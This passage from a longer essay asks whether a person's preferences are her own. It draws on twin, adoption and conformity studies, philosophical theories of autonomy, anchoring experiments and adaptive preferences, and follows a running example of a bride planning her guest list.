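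In the same families, however, the researchers found no significant influence of the parental home on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. Experiences that family members didn't share accounted for 37% of the variance, compared with 14% for authoritarianism. So the estimated effect of upbringing can differ even between two related political attitudes measured in the same people.

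### What happens when people leave home

If children merely go along with their parents' views, they should resemble their parents less once they move out. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before young adulthood, while the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adult life.

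Religion seems to follow a similar course. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12% of the variance in earlier religiousness and 44% in current religiousness, while the share explained by the environment the twins had in common fell from 56% to 18%. However, the earlier figures rely on memory, and people may remember themselves as having been more like their families than they were.

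A common explanation for why genes matter more as people get older is that adults choose more of their surroundings. A teenager hears whatever her parents say at dinner, but at twenty-five she picks friends and newspapers that suit her temperament, and these influence her. If so, the "genetic" share includes a good deal of social influence from surroundings people chose.

The newer German data don't fit this account well. Kandler and colleagues compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They had predicted that the genetic share would rise with age, but found no significant rise. For authoritarianism, surroundings that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings had a negligible influence at 15 and a significant one in the adults. The researchers suggest that this is because twins talk more about politics as they grow up, with each other and with the same friends. But the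 three age groups were different people, born in different years, and the questionnaire had only four items on authoritarianism, so the study isn't strong evidence against the earlier work.

Studies of adopted children measure parents' influence more directly. Adopted children don't get their genes from the parents who raise them, so any resemblance between them must come from the environment, unless agencies place children with similar families. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families*, studied 394 families whose children were over thirty. Parents' and children's attitudes correlated strongly in both kinds of family. For most of the seven attitudes measured, the researchers found that both parents had influenced their children through genes and by other means. Genes had the largest effects on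 religiousness and social liberalism, and the home had the largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism.

This is good evidence against the idea that parental influence disappears when people move out. Many of the adopted children still shared their adoptive parents' politics after more than a decade of adult life. But agencies screen adoptive parents, so the study probably covered a narrower range of homes than exists in the population, and it may understate how much difference a very unusual home would make.

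Children also play a part in whether they adopt their parents' political values. *The role of child perception and motivation* (2021) divides this process into two steps, in which a child has to recognise what her parents think and then want to think the same. Talking about politics at home helped children recognise their parents' views but didn't make them any keener to agree. Closeness made children want to be like their parents but didn't help them recognise what their parents believed. Education seemed to make children more likely to reject what they thought their parents believed. Ana may have absorbed her aunts' opinion of bachelors partly because she was fond of her aunts.

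### Why a share of variance is not a share of a belief

If genes account for 40% of the variance in an attitude, that figure describes differences between people in one population at one time. It doesn't mean that 40% of any one person's attitude comes from their genes, or that there is a 40% chance that their genes caused it. Suppose Ana wants a large wedding because she is sociable and because she grew up going to large weddings. If she would not have wanted one with either cause missing, her wish can't be divided into a share from each.

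Shares of variance can also fail to show the effect of upbringing on the most thoroughly absorbed beliefs, because everyone in the group holds them. Herodotus's Greeks all refused to eat their dead fathers. A twin study of them would have found no variance, and so no effect of upbringing, although upbringing presumably taught them all to feel that way. If the study had instead included a hundred Greeks and a hundred Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, nationality would have explained all of the variance, even though the Greeks' beliefs had not changed.

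Researchers therefore need to compare societies to learn about beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares. But people in different societies also live in different circumstances, and may want different things for that reason alone.

### One country with two governments

Germany seemed to offer a way around this problem. From 1945 to 1990 East Germans lived under a communist regime with extensive state intervention, while West Germans lived in a market economy. The border followed the victorious armies' occupation zones, not people's views on welfare. After reunification both groups lived under the same government, so a remaining difference in their views could be a product of the old regimes.

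In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially in the older generations, who had lived under communism for longer. In the working-paper version, they report that the gap remained after they controlled for economic incentives, which could have produced the same pattern because East Germans were poorer on average and stood to gain more from redistribution. They calculated that the two populations' preferences would take one to two generations to converge completely.

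That may have been too optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed. It also found signs that parents had passed these preferences on to children born after the communist state ended.

However, the design has a serious weakness, because some of the gap may reflect who lived in the East rather than what the regime did to them. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that many social and economic statistics already differed across the later border before the Second World War. About a fifth of East Germany's population also moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not typical of those who stayed. The gradual convergence still suggests that experience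 mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The kind of influence is also unclear. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, quotes the economists' suggestions that schools had taught the virtues of communism or that people had got used to a large public sector. Someone who has lived with state-run childcare may also know something about it that a West German doesn't. A lasting effect of upbringing can include both indoctrination and experience, and a survey of preferences can't separate them.

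### Daughters of immigrants

Migration allows the opposite comparison, between people who live in the same country but whose families came from different ones. Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, studied American women whose parents had immigrated. They measured the culture of each family's country of origin by its past female employment rate and the typical number of children per woman at the time.

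Those figures reflect the old country's wages and laws as well as its ideas about women. But wages and laws in Italy, for example, couldn't directly affect whether a woman who had grown up in the United States chose to take a job there in 1970. If the old country's figures still predicted her choice, her family or community had probably passed on beliefs or preferences.

The figures predicted how much the women worked and how many children they had, even after the researchers accounted for the women's education and their husbands' characteristics. Fernández and Fogli also concluded that unmeasured skills or ethnic networks were unlikely to explain the pattern. The effect was stronger in ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. This suggests that the women's surroundings helped keep the inherited pattern going, so it is hard to tell whether the women had come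 to share their families' preferences or were meeting their neighbours' expectations.

The evidence on work now looks weaker than the evidence on children. Victor Gay (2023), in a reproduction also titled *Culture*, confirmed the original calculations but could not reproduce the result for work in other samples from the same population. Culture might affect women's employment too unevenly for the effect to show up in every sample, or the original finding might have been partly due to chance.

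### Asch's lines

All these studies concern the results of years of influence, but in the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that a group of strangers could change people's answers within minutes. He asked people in a group to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. All but one of them were secretly working for him, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject's turn. In the version with 123 subjects, 36.8% of their answers on those trials were wrong. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's review of 44 close replications (1996) put the average at 25%.

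People can go along with a group because they don't want to stand out or because they think the group may be right. Psychologists call these *normative* and *informational* influence. In one of Asch's variations, subjects heard the others' answers but wrote down their own in private, and they made far fewer errors. Much of the conformity was therefore only in what people said. But in interviews afterwards, many of the subjects who had yielded frequently said they had decided the majority must be seeing correctly.

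Differences between public and private answers are hard to interpret. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that researchers have usually compared one group's public answers with another group's private ones, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. Writing in private while everybody else speaks aloud spares a subject embarrassment, but it may also change how he sees his relation to the others.

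Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 202 usable participants, each sitting among five confederates. On the six trials where the confederates lied, 33% of answers were wrong. On the other four, almost nobody made a mistake. A randomly chosen half of the participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was still 25%, even though the only drawback to answering correctly was disagreeing with five strangers. A franc is not much money, and a larger reward might have reduced conformity further.

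They then asked the same participants five political questions. The confederates' answers varied at random:

| Should they have more power or freedom? | "Yes" when the group said yes | "Yes" when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government (power) | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions (power) | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association (power) | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens (liberties) | 81% | 33% |
| Companies (freedom) | 46% | 8% |

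The average difference was 38 percentage points. On trade unions, if nobody contradicted the group out of spite, 29% of the students would have said yes either way, 28% would have said no either way, and 43% would have said whatever the group said. If some students did contradict the group out of spite, the share who followed it was larger than 43%.

This estimates how many people would have given a different answer in different company, so it is closer than any share of variance to a starting probability for "I only said that because of the others". It applies to a particular situation, though. Because the students answered aloud, the experiment doesn't show how many had changed their minds. The questions were also general ones that they may rarely have thought about, and a person's settled convictions might be much harder to move. On the other hand, the confederates were strangers, and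 a study in Bosnia and Herzegovina by Ušto and colleagues (2019), summarised in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, found more conformity when the majority belonged to the participant's own group.

Franzen and Mader also tested whether some kinds of people are less likely to conform. Neither intelligence nor self-esteem was significantly related to conformity in the whole sample. On this evidence, being intelligent gives someone little reason to think their own opinions are independent. People who scored higher on openness to experience conformed less, but the researchers measured openness with only two questions and want to see the result replicated.

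### When following others is a way to learn

Paying people for accuracy doesn't always make them more independent. Robert Baron and colleagues (1996), whose experiment Franzen and Mader describe, asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, after two confederates had given wrong answers. The chance of a $20 reward cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Franzen and Mader think their own results cast doubt on such findings, but the two sets of results are compatible if people who care about being right trust their own eyes when they can see clearly and other people when they can't.

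That can be a sensible policy. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of six people, judging alone, has a 70% chance of getting it right. Five of them give one answer and the sixth is inclined to give the other. If the five judged independently, and neither answer was more likely to begin with, the odds that they are right are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

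or about 97%. The sixth person should change her mind, and if she does, she will have been influenced by the group and will probably have learned something true.

But if one of the five made a judgment and the other four repeated it, there is only one judgment against hers, and the odds are even. In both cases she would hear five people agreeing. For Ana, it matters whether each of her aunts had known several people who never married, or the others had picked up "poor man" from the eldest, who was talking about the bachelor next door.

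## What would make a preference a person's own?

Ana may want two hundred guests regardless of what her relatives think and still have got that wish from her family. Whether such a wish is really hers is a question about what philosophers call *autonomy*, which literally means self-rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the requirements for autonomy into competence, such as the ability to reason and to control oneself, and authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. Ana is clearly competent, so the question is whether this one wish is authentic. A person can lack autonomy in one matter while having it in general, like a smoker who can't quit.

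Any plausible account of ordinary autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, because we hold them responsible for what they do and let them make their own mistakes. This rules out the simplest criterion, that a want is a person's own only if nobody else influenced it, since hardly any want would meet it. Philosophers have looked instead at whether the person approves of the want, how she came to have it, whether she would still have it after considering the facts carefully, and what the want is for.

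### Wanting to want it

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. Sider explains Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that leads to action. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug.

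On Frankfurt's account, a want is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. If Ana is glad to be someone who would spend her savings on a night of dancing with everyone she loves, the want is her own, wherever it came from. If she spends the money because she can't bear to look poor, and wishes she could stop caring about that, the want isn't her own, even though nobody is forcing her.

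Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, added a condition on how the approval comes about. A person must identify with what motivates her, and do so with *procedural independence*. This means that no influence may make her identification "in some way alien to the individual" (Dworkin, quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). If a hypnotist had made Ana proud of her love of crowds, her pride wouldn't count.

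Most people would agree about the hypnotist, but the condition depends entirely on what counts as "alien". Ana's family, her teachers and the novels she read also influenced what she is proud of. To separate these influences from hypnosis, we would already need to know which influences leave a person's attitudes her own, which is what the condition was supposed to establish. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

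The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a much-discussed case from the philosopher Thomas Hill, the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She doesn't defer in exchange for favours. As Andrea Westlund points out, she seems to identify wholeheartedly with her wish to defer, so she easily passes Frankfurt's test. Yet many people find it hard to believe that she is governing herself.

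The obvious explanation is that whatever made her defer also made her approve of deferring. But if approval can be conditioned too, Frankfurt's test needs a further test for the approval. Ana may approve of her wish for a large wedding because she thinks of herself as a family person, and her aunts may have taught her to admire family people. We could ask whether she approves of admiring them, and then whether she approves of that. Either the questions never end, or they stop at an attitude that nobody has tested. Philosophers call this the *regress objection*.

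In his later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt spoke of "satisfaction". Roughly, a person is satisfied with a desire if she has no urge to change how things stand with her. He used this state to stop the regress, because it isn't another desire and so needs no further approval. However, this makes the Deferential Wife look more autonomous, because she is completely satisfied, and a thorough enough upbringing would produce the same satisfaction. Scanlon observes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's emphasis moved from whether people own their desires to an ideal of psychic health. Being at peace with one's desires may well be healthy, but it doesn't show where they came from.

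Requiring approval can also be too strict. People recognise many of their own traits without approving of them, and it would be odd if regretting a fault meant that it wasn't really theirs. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, calls this "authentic alienation" and argues that it is a problem for every theory that requires some form of endorsement. Ana might find big weddings vulgar and be embarrassed by how much she wants one, and the wish could still be clearly hers. Partly because of such objections, Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desires. He required instead, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she does. This condition is much weaker and more believable, but most adults meet it for most of their wants, including many that they merely absorbed.

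### How the want came about

If the trouble with the Deferential Wife is what made her approve, perhaps we should look at that directly. In Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a want's history decides whether it is autonomous. Mele, in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
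2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To apply this test, imagine that Ana could watch a film of her childhood. In some scenes she is eight, asleep under a table at a cousin's wedding while her parents dance. In others her aunts keep laughing, over the years, at a neighbour who married on a Tuesday with two witnesses. She might be happy that the dancing shaped her but appalled that the laughter did. The test would then give different results for different parts of the same wish, which seems right.

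It is less clear whose resistance matters. At eight, Ana couldn't have resisted much, and she had few standards of her own by which to object. If the adult Ana judges instead, her judgment was partly formed by the upbringing she is judging. *Autonomous by Default* (Quante, 2013) describes and criticises Christman's later proposal to replace identification with *non-alienation*. Under this test, a want is a person's own if reflecting on how it arose would not alienate her from it. Alienation here is stronger than mild regret, and closer to finding that she can no longer accept the want as part of herself. Ana's wish passes if she can learn the whole story and still recognise the wish as hers, even if she doesn't approve of what her aunts did.

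The best argument that history matters comes from cases of two people with similar minds but different histories. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because over many years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase her competing values and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up with a passion for work, thinks it over and endorses it completely.

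Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same attitudes to them, so if only a person's present state of mind counted, either both would be autonomous or neither would. Most people judge that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Frankfurt accepted that the two have the same status, holding that it makes no difference how people came to identify with their motives. His position is consistent, and it has some appeal because nobody chose the process that formed them. But it implies that the brainwashers did nothing to Beth's self-government, even though they seem to have been hired to take it over.

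Mele's case doesn't show that Ana is like Beth. The brainwashers bypassed an adult's ability to assess her own values and destroyed values she already had, whereas Ana had no wedding plans before her aunts influenced her. Children acquire their first values before they can assess any, so if every want that began this way were suspect, Ann's would be too. The case shows that some histories deprive a person of authorship, but it doesn't settle where ordinary upbringing falls between persuasion and brainwashing, which presumably depends on the upbringing.

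Conditioning can also shape the attitude that Christman's test relies on. In 1980, Robert Young proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it once she knows how she was socialised into it. Christman objected that fierce enough conditioning could control what she identifies with even after she learned its source. He made a similar objection to philosophers who judge a want by how well it fits the rest of a person's character, since someone could manipulate an entire life coherently. His own test guards against this by requiring that the person's self-reflection not be inhibited. Yet a girl whose parents drill her in obedience, and teach her that it is the highest virtue, may learn all about the drilling and feel grateful for it. To conclude that her preference for obedience is not her own, we must say that the drilling inhibited her reflection. But most families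 discourage a few awkward questions, and it is hard to say how much discouragement is too much.

The test is more informative when a want fails it. If Ana learns how she came to want something and recoils, she has good reason to doubt that the want is her own. If she doesn't recoil, there may have been nothing wrong with how she came to want it, or the conditioning may have worked.

Christman argued that for any supposedly bad process of forming preferences, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his craving hasn't lost control of his life to the hypnotist. This is a good reply to the suggestion that we simply check for a fixed list of bad processes, but we still need a way to test whether the smoker's wish to visit the hypnotist is his own.

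### Whether the want survives the facts

Another approach tests a desire against information, regardless of the desire's history. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant available facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when they bear on the desire. Nobody may use praise, threats or authority to influence her. Brandt drew on the psychology of learning. If a person came to want something because she associated it with something pleasant, the desire should fade as she repeatedly pictures the thing as it really is, without the pleasant association, much as Pavlov's dogs would stop salivating at a signal that no longer came before food.

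To test her wish for a two-hundred-guest wedding by Brandt's procedure, Ana could picture the facts for and against it several evenings in a row. The wedding will last about five hours, so even if she spent every minute talking to her guests, each would get ninety seconds. She could also picture the hall's invoice, the flat she might have bought a year sooner, and her grandmother being led onto the dance floor. If the wish fades, it depended on not thinking about such things. If she wants the party as much as before, Brandt counts the wish as rational, however she came by it.

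This criterion is the closest to the idea of a want that a person would keep after informed reflection, and it is useful for wants that rest on false beliefs. But some conditioned wants would survive it. Brandt accepted that a desire might be too deeply ingrained for any amount of vivid information to remove, and that it would then count as rational. Beth's passion for philosophy would also survive, because the brainwashers told her nothing false about philosophy. The Deferential Wife's wish to defer might survive too, since she might know precisely what she has given up.

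Some perfectly good desires would also disappear. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard pointed out that a person who vividly pictured other people's digestion might lose the desire to eat in company. The facts are true and in a way relevant, but nobody would conclude that he had never really liked dinner parties, because vividness can overwhelm a desire as well as inform it. David Velleman added, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. Ana could think of ninety seconds per guest as a receiving line or as two hundred people who all came to see her, and being told to picture it vividly wouldn't help her choose between the two.

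A want can be ill-informed and still be a person's own, as when Ana wants the hall because she has misread the price. Christman made the related point that requiring a desire to be objectively justified would disconnect autonomy from the judgments real people make. Brandt was defining rational desire, so this is less an objection to his theory than to using it to define ownership.

### What the want is for

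All these criteria are *procedural*. They allow a person to want anything, provided she came to want it, or reflects on it, in the right way. Some feminist philosophers think this is why the criteria fail to exclude the Deferential Wife. In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), Natalie Stoljar named and defended the intuition that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. She discussed the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women who had taken risks with contraception. Many had weighed the costs and benefits with some care, so they could pass the procedural tests. But some of the costs they weighed came from norms, such as the idea that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex. Stoljar argued that their decisions were not autonomous, because the women had absorbed false and oppressive ideas about their own worth and reasoned from them.

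*Strong substantive* theories restrict what a person can autonomously want. On such a theory, a wish to be subservient can't be autonomous, however long someone reflects on it. A wish to dance with two hundred people isn't oppressive in itself, and on Stoljar's view it could be autonomous, depending on Ana's reason for it. It would not be autonomous if she wanted the crowd because she believed that a woman is a failure until everyone has seen her married, even if she endorsed the wish and knew its history and what the wedding would cost.

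The main objection is that this lets a philosopher's own values decide which women are capable of running their lives. Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy describes Uma Narayan's discussion of the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan refuses to treat them as dupes. She would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person has a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or someone is literally coercing her. Diana Meyers similarly doubts we could show that women who comply with norms of genital cutting never do so autonomously, since some of them value marriage, children or cultural cohesion more than bodily integrity.

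The charge of paternalism is strongest when somebody proposes to act on the diagnosis. A philosopher can think Ana's wish isn't autonomous and still think it would be outrageous to stop her. But calling her wish non-autonomous still does harm, because people who are thought not to know their own minds tend to lose arguments about their own lives. Narayan's minimal standard avoids this harm and suits a state deciding when to interfere. It is little help to Ana, because she already meets it as a normal adult under no coercion and would still like to know whether the wish is hers.

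Another problem with Stoljar's criterion is that it seems to answer a different question. Whether a norm is false looks separate from whether a person has made it her own, since people can be wrong about value without anyone else's influence. Perhaps the Ana who fears being a failure is better described as holding a conditioned belief about women's worth. If so, she can examine that belief, and her desire for the crowd may fade along with it. Strong substantive theories would then be right that something is wrong, but they would misidentify the problem.

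*Weak substantive* theories keep some of the intuition with fewer drawbacks. They require an attitude to oneself such as self-respect or trust in one's own judgment, and leave the person free to want whatever she likes. On these theories, the Deferential Wife's preference isn't her own because she counts her own interests as less important, not because she does the housework. Westlund proposes that people can be freely committed even to norms that subordinate them, as long as they are prepared to answer to others for the commitment. A woman who can explain why she defers, and who treats a friend's objection as needing a reply, is in a different position from one who can only repeat that her husband prefers it. Being answerable doesn't guarantee a good answer, and articulate people will find it easier than shy ones, but this condition does test for responsiveness to reasons, which conditioning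 tends to suppress.

In *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, Walsh (2023) treats autonomy as a matter of degree that rises and falls over time with a person's competence and her reflection in dialogue with others. A preference that Ana absorbed at eight may therefore be more her own at thirty, even if the preference itself hasn't changed.

### Is there a preference underneath?

Brandt's procedure, like the everyday idea of finding out what one "really" wants, works only if the person already has a preference to find. Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students saw six products and were asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they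 would pay. They had a real chance of having to buy something at these prices, so careless answers could cost them money.

The digits are practically random, but they had a large effect. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers with the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Average offer, lowest numbers | Average offer, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
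| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

At the same time, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They ranked the items consistently even though the amounts they named were arbitrary. The economists argue that a person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices, lets something irrelevant settle the first choice, and then keeps later choices consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle must then offer more for the rare one. An observer who saw only these consistent choices would think the students had firm preferences.

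Ignorance of market prices could explain some of this, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before valuing it. They asked some participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. The 10-cent group then demanded about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group about 60. Their demands did not converge over nine rounds. When participants in another experiment bid against each other in small groups, the bids converged within each group but not between groups that had started from different numbers. A newcomer to one of these groups might have assumed that its going rate reflected something about the noise itself.

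The first number also mattered more than the latest one. Participants who saw the figures 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, each with a different sound, asked for about 45 cents to hear the last sound. Those who saw the same figures in reverse asked for about 63 cents, although they had just seen the lowest. These influences were minutes old and concerned a noise that nobody had any stake in, so the result may not show how childhood shapes preferences.

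Later results have been mixed. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they failed to replicate the effect, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the new data were entirely consistent with the original. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to their abstract, which Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Each fifth in the table contained only about eleven students, so the threefold differences are probably not typical.

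Even the original results are compatible with people having preferences. In one experiment the economists also asked participants to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by seconds or buying spoiled milk. The random number changed their price for the noise but not its place in the ranking. However, the arbitrariness also appeared when no money was involved. Participants who had to choose between an unpleasant drink and the noise would put up with about 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if the opening question mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it mentioned three. So people may know which of two things they like better but have very little idea how much of one they would give up for the other. Ana may be sure that she wants both a party and a flat, but have no settled idea of how many guests she would give up for a larger flat.

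### The inner rational agent

Economists often respond to such findings by trying to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize this method, which they call *preference purification*, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). Its defenders imagine a chooser with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman counts conformity among the flaws that can distort preferences, so purified preferences are very close to genuine preferences.

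Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose real preferences would emerge if the shell were removed. Psychologists have no evidence of any such agent, and the same mental processes produce both people's errors and their sensible choices. Removing an error also doesn't always reveal a right answer. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it isn't clear which figure is the mistake.

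In one thought experiment, Joe visits a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner shares all of Joe's feelings but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he can follow his inclination to take the one in front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. If we insisted that a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and we would have no reason to think Joe had that ranking all along.

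Even if Ana were perfectly informed and free from all pressure, she might be in the same position. She could know how every possible wedding would go and still find no reason to choose eighty guests over two hundred, or two hundred over eighty. If so, it makes no sense to ask which number her family talked her out of.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural reading, we can make a person's preferences more coherent without purification's strangest assumption, that a flawless reasoner lives inside her. But incoherent preferences can usually be made coherent in more than one way. A student who wants $7 for a mug and would pay $3 for it could settle on either figure, or on $5. The business students with high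 social security numbers already had coherent preferences, so this kind of correction would not change them.

### What survives

Some preferences are uncontroversial on any view. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making a mistake, because everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing. They also describe a cautious proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel to keep only the rankings that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and to accept gaps where rankings change. Infante and colleagues find this rather unhelpful for planning policy, since the gaps may be large. A person thinking about her own life can tolerate such gaps more easily than a planner can.

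Suppose Ana draws up her guest list twice. The first time, she starts with everyone she knows and crosses people out, stopping at 180. A month later, she starts with an empty page and adds only those she would miss, stopping at 60. All 60 were also on the first list. She then has a genuine preference for having those 60 people there, at least in the sense that it doesn't depend on how she made the list, though she may still have absorbed it from her family. She may have no preference yet about the other 120, in which case inviting them to please her mother wouldn't override a truer wish.

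She may also form a preference about them by deciding. The criteria of endorsement and history can apply to a want she formed last week, because neither requires it to have been there all along. If she settles on 180 after thinking about the money, her mother and the aunts who laughed at the neighbour, and she can still stand by the choice, there is a good case for calling it hers.

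## When does a preference shaped by limited options lose its authority?

Ana could have had either of her guest lists. Other people come to prefer what they have because they can't get the alternative, like the fox in Aesop's fable. In La Fontaine's version, the fox is nearly dying of hunger but can't reach some ripe grapes, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

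In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster gave preferences shaped by a person's options their usual name, *adaptive preferences*. In Elster's account, the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because a causal process working "behind his back" brings his wants into line with what he can get. He doesn't decide to stop, and he doesn't notice why he has.

Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, calls the fox a slightly inaccurate example. The fox has acquired a false belief about the grapes, which anyone could correct by throwing him one. He might instead have lost his desire for them, which is a harder case because there would be no false belief to correct.

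Elster contrasts adaptive preference formation with *character planning*, in which a person sees that she can't have something and deliberately sets out to want what she can have. Stoics and Buddhists have recommended this. Elster thought that adaptive preference formation usually involves running down what is out of reach, often more than necessary, while character planning tends to involve valuing what is within reach more highly. He later thought he had been too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their own characters. Some states of mind elude anyone who aims at them. Trying to fall asleep, for example, can keep a person awake. Similarly, someone who tries hard not to mind a disappointment may still mind it, and also feel that she has failed.

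Elster criticized the utilitarian idea that a society should satisfy people's wants as far as it can. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian of this kind must say that he loses nothing when others keep them from him. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he is sure he won't get them, so Elster found it hard to see how the fox's preferences could justify keeping the grapes from him. Holton adds that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so their wants couldn't help a government choose between policies.

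### Settling for very little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea more widely, to people who accept severe deprivation. Sen argued that people with very hard lives often learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring their satisfaction makes their lives look better than they are. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were particularly deprived.

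In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer in Kerala who carried bricks for years at lower pay than the men and seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She lists what she considers central to anyone's quality of life, and she keeps these things on the list even though many women have not wanted them for themselves.

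Jayamma's case differs from the fox's because she never sought equal pay and then decided it wasn't worth having. Ingrid Robeyns makes a similar distinction in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Elster described one unconscious mechanism, whereas writers in Sen and Nussbaum's tradition use "adaptive preferences" for many ways of adjusting to bad circumstances. A woman who says she is content with low pay may never have heard of anyone earning more, or may think she deserves no better. Or she may know that she would lose her job if she complained.

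Nussbaum accepts that some adaptation is healthy. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks it is good that most people adjust such ambitions to what they can achieve. So she can't object to Jayamma's attitude simply because it is adaptive, and her objection depends instead on her list of central capabilities.

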